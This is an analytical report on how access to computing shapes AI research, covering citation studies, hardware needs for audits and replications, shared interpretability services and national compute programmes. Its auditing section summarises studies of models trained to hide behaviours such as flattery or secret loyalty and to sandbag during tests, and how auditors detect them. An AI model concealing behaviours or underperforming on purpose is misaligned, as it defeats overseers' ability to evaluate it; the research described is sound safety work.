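In natural language processing, papers now report their hardware often enough to allow a more detailed analysis. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* covers 13,921 papers from the main programmes of three conferences, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, between 2020 and 2025. The share giving both the model and number of GPUs rose from about 15 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in 2025, and 5,360 papers did so in all. Papers with industry authors were about as likely to report this as papers without them, once the researchers allowed for year, conference and topic. Comparisons between companies and universities are therefore less likely to be biased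 by differences in reporting, although people with unusually little or unusually much hardware may still report it less often.

### Does more hardware help a paper get accepted?

The foundation-model researchers write in their introduction that greater access to GPUs is associated with higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences, and in their conclusion they link more compute to a better chance of publishing in top venues. If true, this would be the most important result in this literature, because it would mean that differences in equipment affect researchers' careers through reviewers' decisions.

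The researchers' data can't show whether acceptance rates differed at seven of the eight conferences, because it covers only accepted papers. Of the eight, only ICLR makes its rejected papers public.

The evidence from ICLR is also weak. Rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average and had fewer authors, but the researchers describe the distributions of accepted and rejected papers as "very similar". A few very large projects can shift these averages substantially, so a handful of accepted papers from large companies could account for the difference. Hardly any ICLR papers matched the search terms before 2024, so the comparison relies on little more than one year of data. The team also removed 123 rejected or withdrawn papers that another conference in the dataset had accepted, which took some of the best work out of the rejected group.

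It is unclear whether access to more GPUs helps papers get through peer review. The requests for unaffordable experiments reported in Lee and colleagues' survey suggest that it might. COLM reminds reviewers that most researchers have no access to large-scale compute. An experiment that sent reviewers versions of the same paper reporting different amounts of hardware would provide better evidence than another correlational study.

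### Measuring a paper's hardware

To compare papers that used different chips, the NLP researchers calculate a capacity for each one:

capacity = the largest value of (number of GPUs × peak throughput of one GPU) among the set-ups the paper reports

Throughput here means the manufacturer's rating of how many 16-bit arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second. For example, a paper might report using four A100s for its main experiment and eight V100s for a smaller one. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 teraflops (trillion operations a second) and the common version of the V100 at 112. The first set-up therefore has 4 × 312 = 1,248 teraflops and the second has 8 × 112 = 896. The researchers use the larger figure, 1,248, as the paper's capacity. They don't add the two because authors often describe the same machines more than once.

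Among papers that report their hardware, median computing capacity rose from about 91 teraflops in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, an almost fourteenfold increase. Newer chips and somewhat larger set-ups explain most of the increase.

Like Epoch AI's H100-equivalents, the formula measures arithmetic but not memory, so a paper's score doesn't show whether its authors could have loaded a large open model.

Capacity is also only an upper limit on compute, and actual use may be far lower. A group that runs eight GPUs for an hour uses 8 GPU-hours, and one that runs them for three months uses about 17,500, yet both papers get the same score. The researchers considered measuring actual use instead and checked 240 papers that reported GPUs. Only 92 gave any indication of running time, number of runs or similar details, and they did so in forms too varied to combine.

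### Capacity and citations

Each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by computing capacity had 83.9 to 89.9 percent of the reported capacity but received 27 to 32 percent of the citations and 20 to 33 percent of the awards. The researchers conclude that hardware is much more concentrated than impact.

The fifth of papers with the most hardware received 27 to 32 percent of citations, roughly one and a half times the share of about 20 percent they would get if hardware made no difference. The most-cited papers must have received a good deal more, because citations are also very unequal. In the foundation-model study, the median paper had 8 citations and the average paper had 40.

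A similar problem affects the finding that 85.5 percent of high-capacity papers were not highly cited. The researchers define "high-capacity" as the top 20 percent and "highly cited" as the top 10 percent, so at least half of high-capacity papers could not be highly cited even if hardware fully determined citations. Comparing the groups is more informative. Of the high-capacity papers, 14.5 percent were highly cited, against 9.1 percent of the others. High-capacity papers were also 2.14 times as likely to be in the top 5 percent by citations. This part of the analysis assumes that a paper used one GPU if it names a GPU but gives no number, which probably counts some large projects as small and weakens the link between hardware and citations.

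The main regression uses 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023. It ranks each paper's citations against those of papers on the same topic from the same year, and adjusts for conference, team size and number of organisations. Ten times the computing capacity was associated with a citation rank 3.52 percentile points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.27 to 5.77). A group that moved from one GPU to ten of the same type would expect its paper to rank at about the 53.5th percentile instead of the 50th. Doubling the hardware, a more realistic goal for most labs, corresponds to a rise of about one point.

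Adding computing capacity to the model raised R², the share of the variation in rankings that the model accounts for, by 0.0042, or less than half a percentage point. The hardware reported in a paper is therefore almost no help in predicting whether the paper will become influential.

Citations are hard to predict from almost anything, so a low R² doesn't mean that the effect of hardware is negligible. The same study estimates that ten times the computing capacity is associated with 61.2 percent more citations on average. Both results can be right, because another 1,000 citations barely change the ranking of a paper that already has 2,000 but considerably raise its group's average. The most likely explanation is that hardware matters little for most papers and more for the few that are highly cited.

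The estimate of 3.52 points could overstate or understate the effect of more compute. Better-known teams have more GPUs and also get more citations for other reasons. When the researchers adjusted for the authors' earlier citations, their experience and their institution's visibility, the estimate fell from 3.13 to 2.74 points in the 2,077 papers with complete data. They did not adjust for funding source. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), large technology companies funded about 10 percent of papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, and these papers have more impact. Some of the apparent benefit of GPUs may come from the name, contacts or publicity that come with company funding.

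Ranking papers only within their topic, on the other hand, could understate the effect of compute. Reported capacity was highest in work on LLM agents and code models and low in syntax and sentiment analysis. If researchers with plenty of GPUs can move into a fashionable topic and those without them can't, the resulting difference in citations is an effect of compute that the regression leaves out by design.

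*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* also reports that citations are linked weakly to the number of GPUs and more strongly to total throughput. This link adds little to the NLP result. The team counted citations in March 2025, more than two years after the 2022 papers appeared but about three months after those from December 2024. They also acknowledge that reputation and networks probably explain part of the pattern.

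### Studies that seem to disagree

The studies differ on whether companies have better hardware than universities. Besiroglu and colleagues found a fivefold difference at NeurIPS, and in the NLP papers industry participation was associated with 85 percent more capacity. The foundation-model researchers found no significant difference. Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the studies classify joint papers. The first two count a paper as industry if any author works for a company, while the third uses the senior author's first affiliation. If a doctoral student used Google's machines during an internship and a professor was the senior author, the paper counts as industry in the first two studies and academic in the third. Ahmed and Wahed showed that companies expanded mainly through joint papers, so the choice of method can change how many papers are classified.

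Universities can produce most of a fast-growing AI literature while their share of compute-heavy topics falls. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) examined AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and found that academic institutions contributed the most throughout, as the number of preprints collected per year grew from 12,520 to 44,832.

Maganur and Kejriwal also describe collaboration between universities and companies as "suppressed", although Ahmed and Wahed found that it had risen sharply. Maganur and Kejriwal mean that it is less common than it would be if authors chose partners at random. Most authors write with colleagues at their own institution, so collaboration could grow for years and still remain below that baseline.

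The most important apparent conflict is between Ahmed and Wahed, who believe that compute decides who takes part, and the NLP study, in which compute hardly predicts citations. Ahmed and Wahed look at who gets into the conferences, while the NLP study covers only accepted papers. Suppose reviewers accept a paper if its ideas and experiments together are good enough. A group with two GPUs then needs better ideas to get in than a group with 200. The accepted papers from groups with little hardware will therefore have unusually good ideas, and their citations will compare well with those of other papers. The link between compute and citations could look weak precisely because compute was a serious barrier to acceptance.

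Nobody knows how strong this effect is, because measuring it would require papers that reviewers rejected or that nobody wrote. The NLP researchers partly checked for it by repeating their analysis on 9,917 papers from Findings, a separate publication track at the same conferences. The estimate there was slightly larger, at 4.6 points, but the difference from the main programme was well within chance. Findings papers also passed review, so this check doesn't cover work that nobody submitted.

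Like the surveys, the NLP study largely misses research that relies on an API. It excludes papers that report no GPUs from the capacity figures instead of counting them as having none. This omission probably has little effect on the citation results, which stop at papers from 2023, but a much larger effect on any claim about how researchers get their compute now.

Citations are also a poor measure of the value of some work that open models make possible. An audit that finds a widely used model giving dangerous medical advice in Swahili may do more good than a popular benchmark, yet get a tenth of the citations. If the audit needed eight GPUs and the benchmark needed two, more computing power would appear to go with less impact in the publication records.

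## What audits and replications require, and who can do them

Auditing an open-weight model doesn't require the developer's permission, but what an auditor can find out depends on their hardware and skill. One kind of audit also depends on whether the developer has published the training data.

### Four kinds of audit

In the simplest audit, the auditor sends prompts to a model and checks the answers for bias, falsehoods or dangerous advice. If a company hosts the model, the auditor needs no GPU, even for Kimi K3. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated auditor that writes 25,000 tokens in each investigation. Writing that much costs 11 cents at SiliconFlow's output price for GLM-5.2, which is $4.40 per million tokens. The full cost is higher because the auditor has to reread the conversation as it grows and the audited model has to answer.

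A fine-tuning audit tests how well a model's safeguards hold when someone trains it further, and whether it has abilities it doesn't show in ordinary use. This matters especially for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it.

An auditor can also read a model's activations, look for patterns that accompany a behaviour such as refusing a request, and alter them to see how the behaviour changes. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared German service for this work, which used one 48 GB GPU for GPT-2 (124 million parameters), two for an 8-billion-parameter model and five for a 70-billion-parameter model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the memory needed for a 530-billion-parameter model at 1 terabyte at 16 bits, or thirteen 80 GB GPUs, which in practice means two servers.

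Auditors can trace a behaviour to the training data only with fully open models, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI or the Swiss model Apertus. They can search the data for the source of a false claim, or check whether it contains the questions in a benchmark. Searching takes disk space and ordinary processors more than GPUs, since a trillion tokens of text occupy roughly 4 terabytes. But finding a passage in the data doesn't prove that it caused the behaviour. The strictest test is to train the model again without the passage, which Khandelwal estimates would take 18 days on four A100s for Pythia-1B and 170 days for Pythia-6.9B.

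The table combines these published figures with the memory arithmetic for LoRA and QLoRA.

| Kind of audit | About 8 billion parameters | About 70 billion parameters | Largest open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying a hosted model | No GPU | No GPU | No GPU |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA or QLoRA | One 24 GB GPU | One 48 GB GPU, with short texts | Eight 80 GB GPUs for GLM-5.2 |
| Reading activations | Two 48 GB GPUs | Five 48 GB GPUs | Thirteen 80 GB GPUs for 530 billion parameters |
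| Retraining without part of the data | 16,000 GPU-hours | At least 160,000 GPU-hours | Impossible without the data |

Reading activations appears to need more hardware than fine-tuning, partly because the fine-tuning figures for the larger models assume 4-bit weights and partly because the German service had 16 users. A researcher working alone could probably inspect a 70-billion-parameter model on four 48 GB GPUs, since its weights take 141 GB at 16 bits. That hardware is within reach of the better-equipped half of the academics in Khandelwal's survey, but four RTX 3090s would not have enough memory.

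### Is querying enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a model will miss important problems. A model accepts too many possible inputs for auditors to test them all, so they have to guess which ones matter. Ordinary test sets have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past the safeguards) and backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a hidden trigger).

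The auditor's choice of queries can also bias the result. A model may pass a statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the flaw. An auditor who sees only the answers can't easily study the model separately from any filters the host has added.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends querying as a minimum, not a substitute for everything else. Queries show how a system would behave in practice, and the same test works on models of any design. Querying also carries fewer risks than stronger access, though this advantage mostly disappears with open-weight models because an auditor can't leak weights that are already public.

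Both of these papers argue mainly from earlier research. Two later experiments compare the methods directly, and they point in different directions.

Sheshadri's team trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An automated auditor running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses each time. It found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 52 to 58 percent when a second model wrote many varied prompts for it.

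Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best querying tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent. They made almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations, and one of them reduced the overall success rate to 22 percent.

This is good news for auditors without GPUs, but the most successful tool gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, and many chat services don't allow that. An auditor would need a host that does, or a machine that can run the model. The result may also reflect the automated auditor's limits more than the tools'. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools surfaced useful evidence in separate tests, but the auditor used them too little or couldn't tell the evidence from noise. A skilled person might do better. Even with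 the best tool, the auditor missed the hidden behaviour in 42 percent of runs, which supports Casper's view of querying, although reading activations didn't solve the problem either.

The other experiment supports Casper more clearly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One group prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B, two of which were sandbagging, and another group had to identify the sandbagging models.

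The second group had 160 person-hours, could query the models, and had some tools for reading their activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging the three that were not sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

That is still a poor score, but fine-tuning was much better at showing what the models could do. A very small amount of further training on the tested task brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the other models too, which made it a weak way to identify the sandbagging ones, but this hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues warn that they had few models and a single team of auditors, and that fine-tuning might not work on models that learned to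 sandbag in some other way.

The hardware an auditor needs depends on what they are testing for. Querying a model of any size can reveal many unwanted behaviours at little cost. Ruling out a hidden ability requires fine-tuning the model, which for GLM-5.2 means having access to a full server. A small university may find it harder to get the 240 hours of expert time in the sandbagging study than the GPUs.

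### Do researchers neglect the largest open models?

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that the compute gap leaves influential models less examined. Companies alone built 16 of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, while universities alone built one. Companies also share less of their code, so outsiders have less to test.

Companies have reasons to examine their own models, since understanding a model's limits helps them make a more useful product. But Besiroglu and his co-authors doubt that these reasons are strong enough, because customers and regulators often can't judge the risks, society as a whole bears harms such as lower trust in what people read online, and the first company to release a product gains an advantage. Academics are more independent and more willing to publish bad news. The paper gives the example of a Google researcher who reportedly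 lost their job over an article on the risks of large language models.

The argument is plausible, but Besiroglu's team infers the lack of scrutiny from who builds models and who shares code, without measuring how much anyone examines the models. Their own example, BERT, shows that a company's model can attract intense study once it is public, since researchers coined the word "BERTology" for work on it. But BERT is tiny by current standards and runs on almost any GPU. If compute limits scrutiny, we would expect researchers to study small open models closely and large ones rarely.

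Fiotto-Kaufman's team examined 184 interpretability papers, which try to explain how models work internally. They looked up how the largest open-weight model in each paper scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25 percent. In 60.6 percent of the papers since February 2023, when better open models were becoming available, that model still scored below 40 percent.

The survey is useful but not conclusive. It measures models' ability rather than their size, its papers come from a single review published in 2024, and the team was arguing for its own service for studying large models. Interpretability researchers also have a good scientific reason to start with small models, which are easier to understand.

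Some more recent work uses larger models, but often only up to about 70 billion parameters. Both auditing experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Houston, used models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, and *LatentLens* (2026), on how language models represent images, also went up to 72 billion. These four papers are not a representative sample, but Kimi K3 has almost 40 times as many parameters as the largest model in any of them.

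Hardware could easily explain such a limit. The median paper in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* used four GPUs. Four 80 GB A100s can comfortably hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, but they can't hold GLM-5.2.

The German service offers some evidence that hardware is only part of the explanation. Its 16 users, all interpretability researchers from Europe, could use a 70-billion-parameter model for free. They mostly chose GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and many of the models they asked the service to add were also small. Convenience may explain some of this, because downloading activations could take up to 30 minutes. But habit probably mattered too, as did the limited time, since the pilot lasted six weeks.

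### Do findings on small models hold for large ones?

If findings on small models reliably held for large ones, few researchers would need a large machine. The evidence is mixed.

Researchers often find a "direction" in a model's activations that corresponds to something meaningful, such as refusing a request. Adding the refusal direction makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less. Finding a direction normally takes labelled examples for each model. The best evidence that directions can transfer between models comes from Armstrong's team. They ran the same unlabelled prompts through two models, fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and used the map to transfer the refusal direction. They did this for 110 pairs of models, and also transferred directions for correct answers and for sentiment.

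How much of the effect survived depended on the prompts used to fit the map. A map fitted on one kind of text may fail on another, and Armstrong and colleagues think this explains why earlier attempts failed across subjects. They also developed a score that estimates, without labels, how well the prompts cover what the direction requires. The score tracked the results across more than 16,000 runs.

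This could save a poorly equipped lab a lot of work, but not much memory, because somebody still has to run the large model to fit the map and check that the direction works in it. A lab could do the exploratory work on its own GPU, then rent a server for a day at the end.

*LatentLens* presents a method that describes in words what a model represents at each part of an image. The method beat the alternatives on all six ready-made models tested. On a 7-billion-parameter model called Molmo, 86 percent of its descriptions made sense, compared with 78 percent on the 72-billion-parameter version. The alternatives typically scored 11 to 35 percent, but one reached 70 percent on the larger Molmo. A researcher who tested only the small model would have identified the best method but greatly overestimated its advantage on the larger one. The larger models also showed less consistent patterns from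 layer to layer, and the researchers don't yet know why.

A small model can also make a method look worse than it is. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) uses interpretability to reduce the number of tokens models need to process languages such as those written in non-Latin scripts. Across four Qwen3.5 models, the savings generally grew with model size, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter model was an exception, perhaps because it tends to produce reasoning text that interferes with the method. Results from the other three sizes would not have predicted this.

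Some questions need a large model from the start because only very capable models show the behaviour being studied. Fiotto-Kaufman's team cites evidence that many abilities appear only in the largest models. Researchers dispute some of that evidence, and Casper's team notes that certain ways of prompting and scoring can give a false impression of sudden new abilities. Settling the dispute for any particular ability requires running both large and small models.

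### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Northeastern University works with the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois to run the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the shared service for experiments on the internals of large models. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* reports that the National Science Foundation awarded the project $9 million.

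In one published example, a user writes a few lines of Python that set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value and give the model the start of a sentence about truth. The change makes the model produce "lie" where it would have produced "truth". NDIF's software, NNsight, records these lines as a graph of operations for NDIF to run later. Links in the graph mark where the experiment reads a value from the model and where it writes one back.

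Many people can share one copy of a model on NDIF because each user's changes affect only that user's run. Anthropic's internal tool for similar work, Garçon, needs a separate copy for each researcher. Sharing also saves time because the shared copy is usually already in memory. On an ordinary cluster, a researcher has to wait for the model to load, and larger models take longer. In tests with models of up to 66 billion parameters, NDIF was faster overall for those with about 3 billion or more.

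Casper's team would call this "de facto white-box" access, meaning an auditor can run almost any test on a model but can't copy its weights. David Bau, who works on NDIF at Northeastern, is one of Casper's co-authors. The design could in principle let outsiders inspect closed models without exposing their weights, and Fiotto-Kaufman and his co-authors encourage companies to adopt it, though NDIF itself has only open-weight models.

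NDIF's models are fairly old. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds two smaller language models, gpt-oss-20B and GPT-J. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and none of the others came out in 2026. NDIF also loads models on request, so users aren't limited to those already running.

GPU memory limits which models NDIF can load. An undated copy of its home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, describes one server with eight H200s and six servers with four 48 GB A40s each. The H200 server has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, enough for Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits or DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits, but not both at once. If NDIF still has the same hardware, GLM-5.2 would fit on that server at 8 bits, but Kimi K3 would not fit at all.

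NDIF is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded hardware to people with an American affiliation or an American collaborator. Researchers with neither can install NNsight on their own machines, if they have suitable ones. Users can write small training experiments in NNsight, but they can't permanently change NDIF's shared weights, so an auditor who wants to fine-tune a model extensively needs another machine.

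The German service, eDIF, is an attempt to provide the same thing in Europe. Ansbach University of Applied Sciences ran the pilot on eight GPUs in May and June 2025, choosing its 16 users from 29 applicants. The three main models took up all eight GPUs. Because the software couldn't share a GPU between models, GPT-2 occupied a whole 48 GB card, although its weights take about a quarter of a gigabyte. The service sometimes froze or crashed when experiments ran across several GPUs. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few users gave feedback, but all who did wanted to keep their access, and about half estimated that the service had saved them 10 to 30 percent of their time.

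### Replications

A replication should need less compute than the original study because it skips the failed attempts. Yet in Lee's 2021 survey, about a third of language researchers said they often or always lacked the resources to reproduce an earlier result. Their accounts of what stopped them may not be accurate, so it helps to look at actual replication attempts.

In *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023), Storks, Yu and colleagues tried to reproduce results from 24 language-processing papers published between 2018 and 2022, all with public code and data. They allowed two hours to set up each experiment and four hours to run it on a single GPU. They succeeded with four papers. The common reasons for failure were long training times, code that didn't work on their cluster, incomplete instructions and results that didn't match the published ones.

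The team didn't count how often each reason applied, so it's unclear how many of the 20 failures a bigger machine would have prevented. The limits were very tight because the team was looking for experiments that students could do as homework. Four GPU-hours cost about $10 at the rental price Yuan and Long give. A lab that could run four GPUs for a weekend would have almost 50 times as much compute, and might have reproduced several more of the papers.

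In the second part of the study, 93 students used the same type of GPU and were each given one of three papers that the researchers had already reproduced, so nearly all the differences between students were due to something other than compute. Setting up the code took the researchers two hours, but it took the students between under an hour and nearly 30. Differences in skill explained at most 18.5 percent of the variation. In their feedback, the students pointed to clear instructions, tidy code and data that was easy to download.

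Storks and colleagues conclude that authors' efforts to make their work accessible matter most. That is convincing for the three papers in the study, each of which ran in three hours or less. But the team chose these papers for their low compute needs, so the result can't show that documentation matters more than compute for papers in general.

Compute is probably a bigger obstacle to replicating work on today's large models. One of the students' papers used RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters. Repeating all of *AuditBench* would require 11,648 investigations of 70-billion-parameter models. The automated auditor alone would write about 290 million tokens, which would cost around $1,300 at SiliconFlow's output price for GLM-5.2. The replicators would also need GPUs to run the 56 models.

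Sharing models and experiments well can considerably reduce the computing and effort that audits and replications require. Sheshadri's team released its models, so nobody has to train them again, and also made versions based on a 14-billion-parameter model that fits on one 48 GB GPU. NDIF can help with the set-up problems that Storks found, since a researcher can save an experiment as a file and someone else can run it on the same hosted model without rebuilding the original software. This works only while NDIF can still load the model.

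## Evaluations of national computing programmes

A researcher who cannot get eight GPUs for a month on campus may be able to apply for time on a government-funded machine. National programmes are the largest public remedy for the compute gap. Their records show fairly well who uses the machines, but it is much harder to find out what those users would have done without them.

### From a budget to a running job

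A government or funding agency usually starts by paying a university or national laboratory to buy and host a machine. It then invites researchers to submit proposals describing their projects and computing needs, and reviewers choose among them. Winners receive GPU-hours or credits, which normally expire, and submit jobs that wait in a queue until enough GPUs are free. The host's staff maintain the software and help people whose jobs crash.

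Between February and June 2026, the *FAIR-Compute* team interviewed seven British organisations that run, fund or set policy for research computing. One of them, DiRAC, which serves theoretical physics and astronomy, assesses about 67 applications in each round and judges each one twice, once for its science and once for whether the computing request makes sense. Operators estimate that a review takes 60 to 100 person-hours, and award letters go out months after the call opens. The team concludes that manual review, rather than the supply of hardware, limits how far these programmes can grow. But the interviewees were all on the supply side, and they probably see the work involved in reviewing more clearly than doctoral students who are short of GPUs do.

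Winning an allocation doesn't mean that the GPUs are free when the researcher wants them. Schedulers such as Slurm, a widely used program, rank the waiting jobs with a weighted sum, which in simplified form is

priority = a × waiting time + b × fair share + c × service tier + d × job size

The fair-share term falls as a user's recent use rises, so a user who ran a huge job last week drops behind one who ran nothing. The machine's administrators choose the weight of each term. This is as much a policy choice as a technical one, because it in effect decides whether a newcomer with a small job gets ahead of a large physics group.

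*FAIR-Compute* tested rules for ordering jobs on a simulated rush, built from the job records of Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University. Jobs waited 113 minutes on average when the cluster served them in order of arrival and 83 minutes when it ranked them with tuned weights. On Anvil's real records, from months when the cluster was quiet, the choice of rule made almost no difference. Tuning the weights takes little effort and is worth doing on a crowded cluster, but it cannot make up for a shortage of GPUs.

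Most programmes charge for the computing time a user reserves rather than the time the chips spend working, which matters a good deal for language models. A researcher who keeps a model loaded on eight GPUs for a day and prompts it occasionally uses up 192 GPU-hours, even if the GPUs are busy for twenty minutes. DiRAC also makes its credits expire every quarter, and follows up when small projects use less than 50 percent of their allocation or large ones less than 80 percent.

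### The United States

The main American programmes broker researchers' access to machines that other organisations run. ACCESS, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds, replaced XSEDE in September 2022. XSEDE awarded most of its computing time through detailed proposals to a board that met four times a year, according to White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage*. ACCESS awards credits in four tiers, and researchers can choose a machine after receiving them. One credit is worth one processor-hour on a reference machine in San Diego, and each host sets an exchange rate for its own GPUs. ACCESS reports twice as many projects and lead researchers as XSEDE had, and a tenfold rise in AI-related activity, though it does not define "activity" beside the figure.

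The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, with computing, models and software that federal agencies and companies contributed in kind. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) reports that the pilot connected over 400 research teams and educators with these resources in its first 18 months. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a total of about 900 a year later, in all 50 states. The pilot therefore added about 40 teams and educators a month in its latest year, up from about 22 before. These totals include people who wanted software for a class as well as teams that wanted a rack of GPUs, and they don't show how much computing anyone received. NSF counts over 800 research projects.

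In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will build a single portal, write documentation, train users and run a forum where they can raise complaints. It is not allowed to buy or operate the machines that researchers use for their projects, or to run the competitions that decide which resources join. The award, $7 million a year, therefore pays for coordination, and the supply of GPUs still depends on company donations and NSF's other awards.

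One of those awards gave Georgia Tech $20 million in 2025 to build Nexus, a supercomputer designed for AI. Researchers across the country can apply to use it, and Georgia Tech can keep up to a tenth of the capacity for its own staff and students. At Yuan and Long's price for an eight-GPU server, $20 million would buy about 450 GPUs, fewer than half as many as Harvard's Kempner Institute has.

The NAIRR has a weak legal basis. When NSF invited bids for the centre in September 2025, Congress had not authorised a full-scale version despite support in both parties, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. NSF will review the centre after 24 months, and any renewal depends on the budget. The award that supports ACCESS ends in 2027. Researchers planning a three-year project on national machines in late 2026 therefore can't be sure which programme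 will be allocating computing time when the project ends.

NSF also asked the National Academies how it should invest in computing. The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* summarises the resulting 2026 report, which warns that the number of users and the cost of hardware are growing faster than public investment. It recommends partnerships with other agencies and with vendors, and advises NSF to concentrate on what researchers and students need most but cannot get from their own institutions. That rule is sensible but could support different priorities. A Harvard researcher might lack a thousand GPUs for a training run, while a professor at a small college might lack the eight that GLM-5.2 needs, which would cost far less to provide.

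### Who uses the American machines

ACCESS had served 2,082 research institutions by June 2026, and 58,952 people had held an allocation. These figures measure the programme's reach, but an institution with one user counts the same as one with a thousand.

Use is much more concentrated. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023 researchers at R1 universities made up about 71 percent of users and took roughly three-quarters of the computing time. On average, an R1 user got only about a fifth more time than a user from elsewhere, which suggests that the imbalance comes mostly from who becomes a user. If so, making awards more equal among existing users would do little for the smaller universities, and recruiting new users would do more.

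Whether 71 percent is too much depends on what it is compared with. R1 universities employ a large share of the country's researchers, and access to national machines may well be no more concentrated than research funding. Even so, the machines reproduce the gap among universities when they could help narrow it.

White's team found that 35,185 people ran jobs through science gateways between September 2022 and December 2023, three times as many as ran batch jobs directly, though they used only 3 percent of the computing. Most of them went through one of two biology sites. Gateways are websites, each built for a particular research community, that let people run jobs on the national machines without logging in to them. The count is rough because some gateways reported no user numbers and anyone who used two gateways was counted twice. Still, these simple websites seem to have widened access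 more than any change in the size of awards.

No comparable figures exist for language models, and gateway users mostly needed small calculations that a protein-folding or evolutionary-tree program could complete in a single run. The case for hosting open models on shared machines is still similar, because many linguists could write a good set of prompts but would give up if they had to use the command line.

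Training might bring in other universities. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for NSF, recommended pilot projects that include minority-serving institutions and universities outside R1, with special training and hands-on workshops. NSF now also has a programme for regional AI hubs, which would pool equipment closer to the universities that lack it.

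### The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource

Britain bought its own machines for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), starting with Dawn and the much larger Isambard-AI, which has about 5,440 GPUs. Salmon puts the first-stage investment at £250 million, while the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gives £300 million, perhaps because it includes later additions. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists Isambard-AI and a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith.

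UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body, has offered very different amounts of GPU time. For three of its calls, the table shows how many GPUs a project could run continuously and what the time would cost at $2.60 per GPU-hour.

| Call | GPU-hours | Period | GPUs in constant use | Rental value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | up to 5 | up to $26,000 |
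| Innovator | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 11–34 | $130,000–$390,000 |
| AI for Science | 200,000–1,000,000 | 6 months | 46–228 | $520,000–$2.6 million |

UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers its smallest award, Gateway, to first-time users among others. The award is generous for work on existing open models, though much smaller than the million hours in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. It would run an eight-GPU server for 52 days. The job of 50,000 prompts described earlier takes about 110 GPU-hours on a well-configured server, so a Gateway project could run about 90 such jobs. The award is too small for much pre-training, and its three months are a short time for a group that has never used a supercomputer.

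UKRI provides no funding with the Gateway award or the middle award, according to its *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*. Applicants must already employ someone who can use the computing time.

The UK government plans to expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, at a cost of over £1 billion. This is part of the up to £2 billion that its *UK Compute Roadmap* sets aside for public computing. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial tracker, gives the target as 420 AI-exaflops (an AI-exaflop is a billion billion low-precision operations a second) and counts 22 so far, from the two sites that publish a figure. If £250 million bought roughly the first 21, £1 billion will buy the other 400 only if each costs about a fifth as much. That is plausible, since newer chips do far more low-precision arithmetic for the money. But the target doesn't cover memory, so a twentyfold increase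 in exaflops may not provide room for twenty times as many copies of GLM-5.2.

### What the evaluation of the AIRR can show

The government paid the consultancy London Economics £265,224, about 0.1% of the programme's cost, to evaluate the first stage of the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The brief, reproduced in BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, was to assess whether the AIRR had improved access to computing and whether this led to more science, a more skilled workforce and safer AI.

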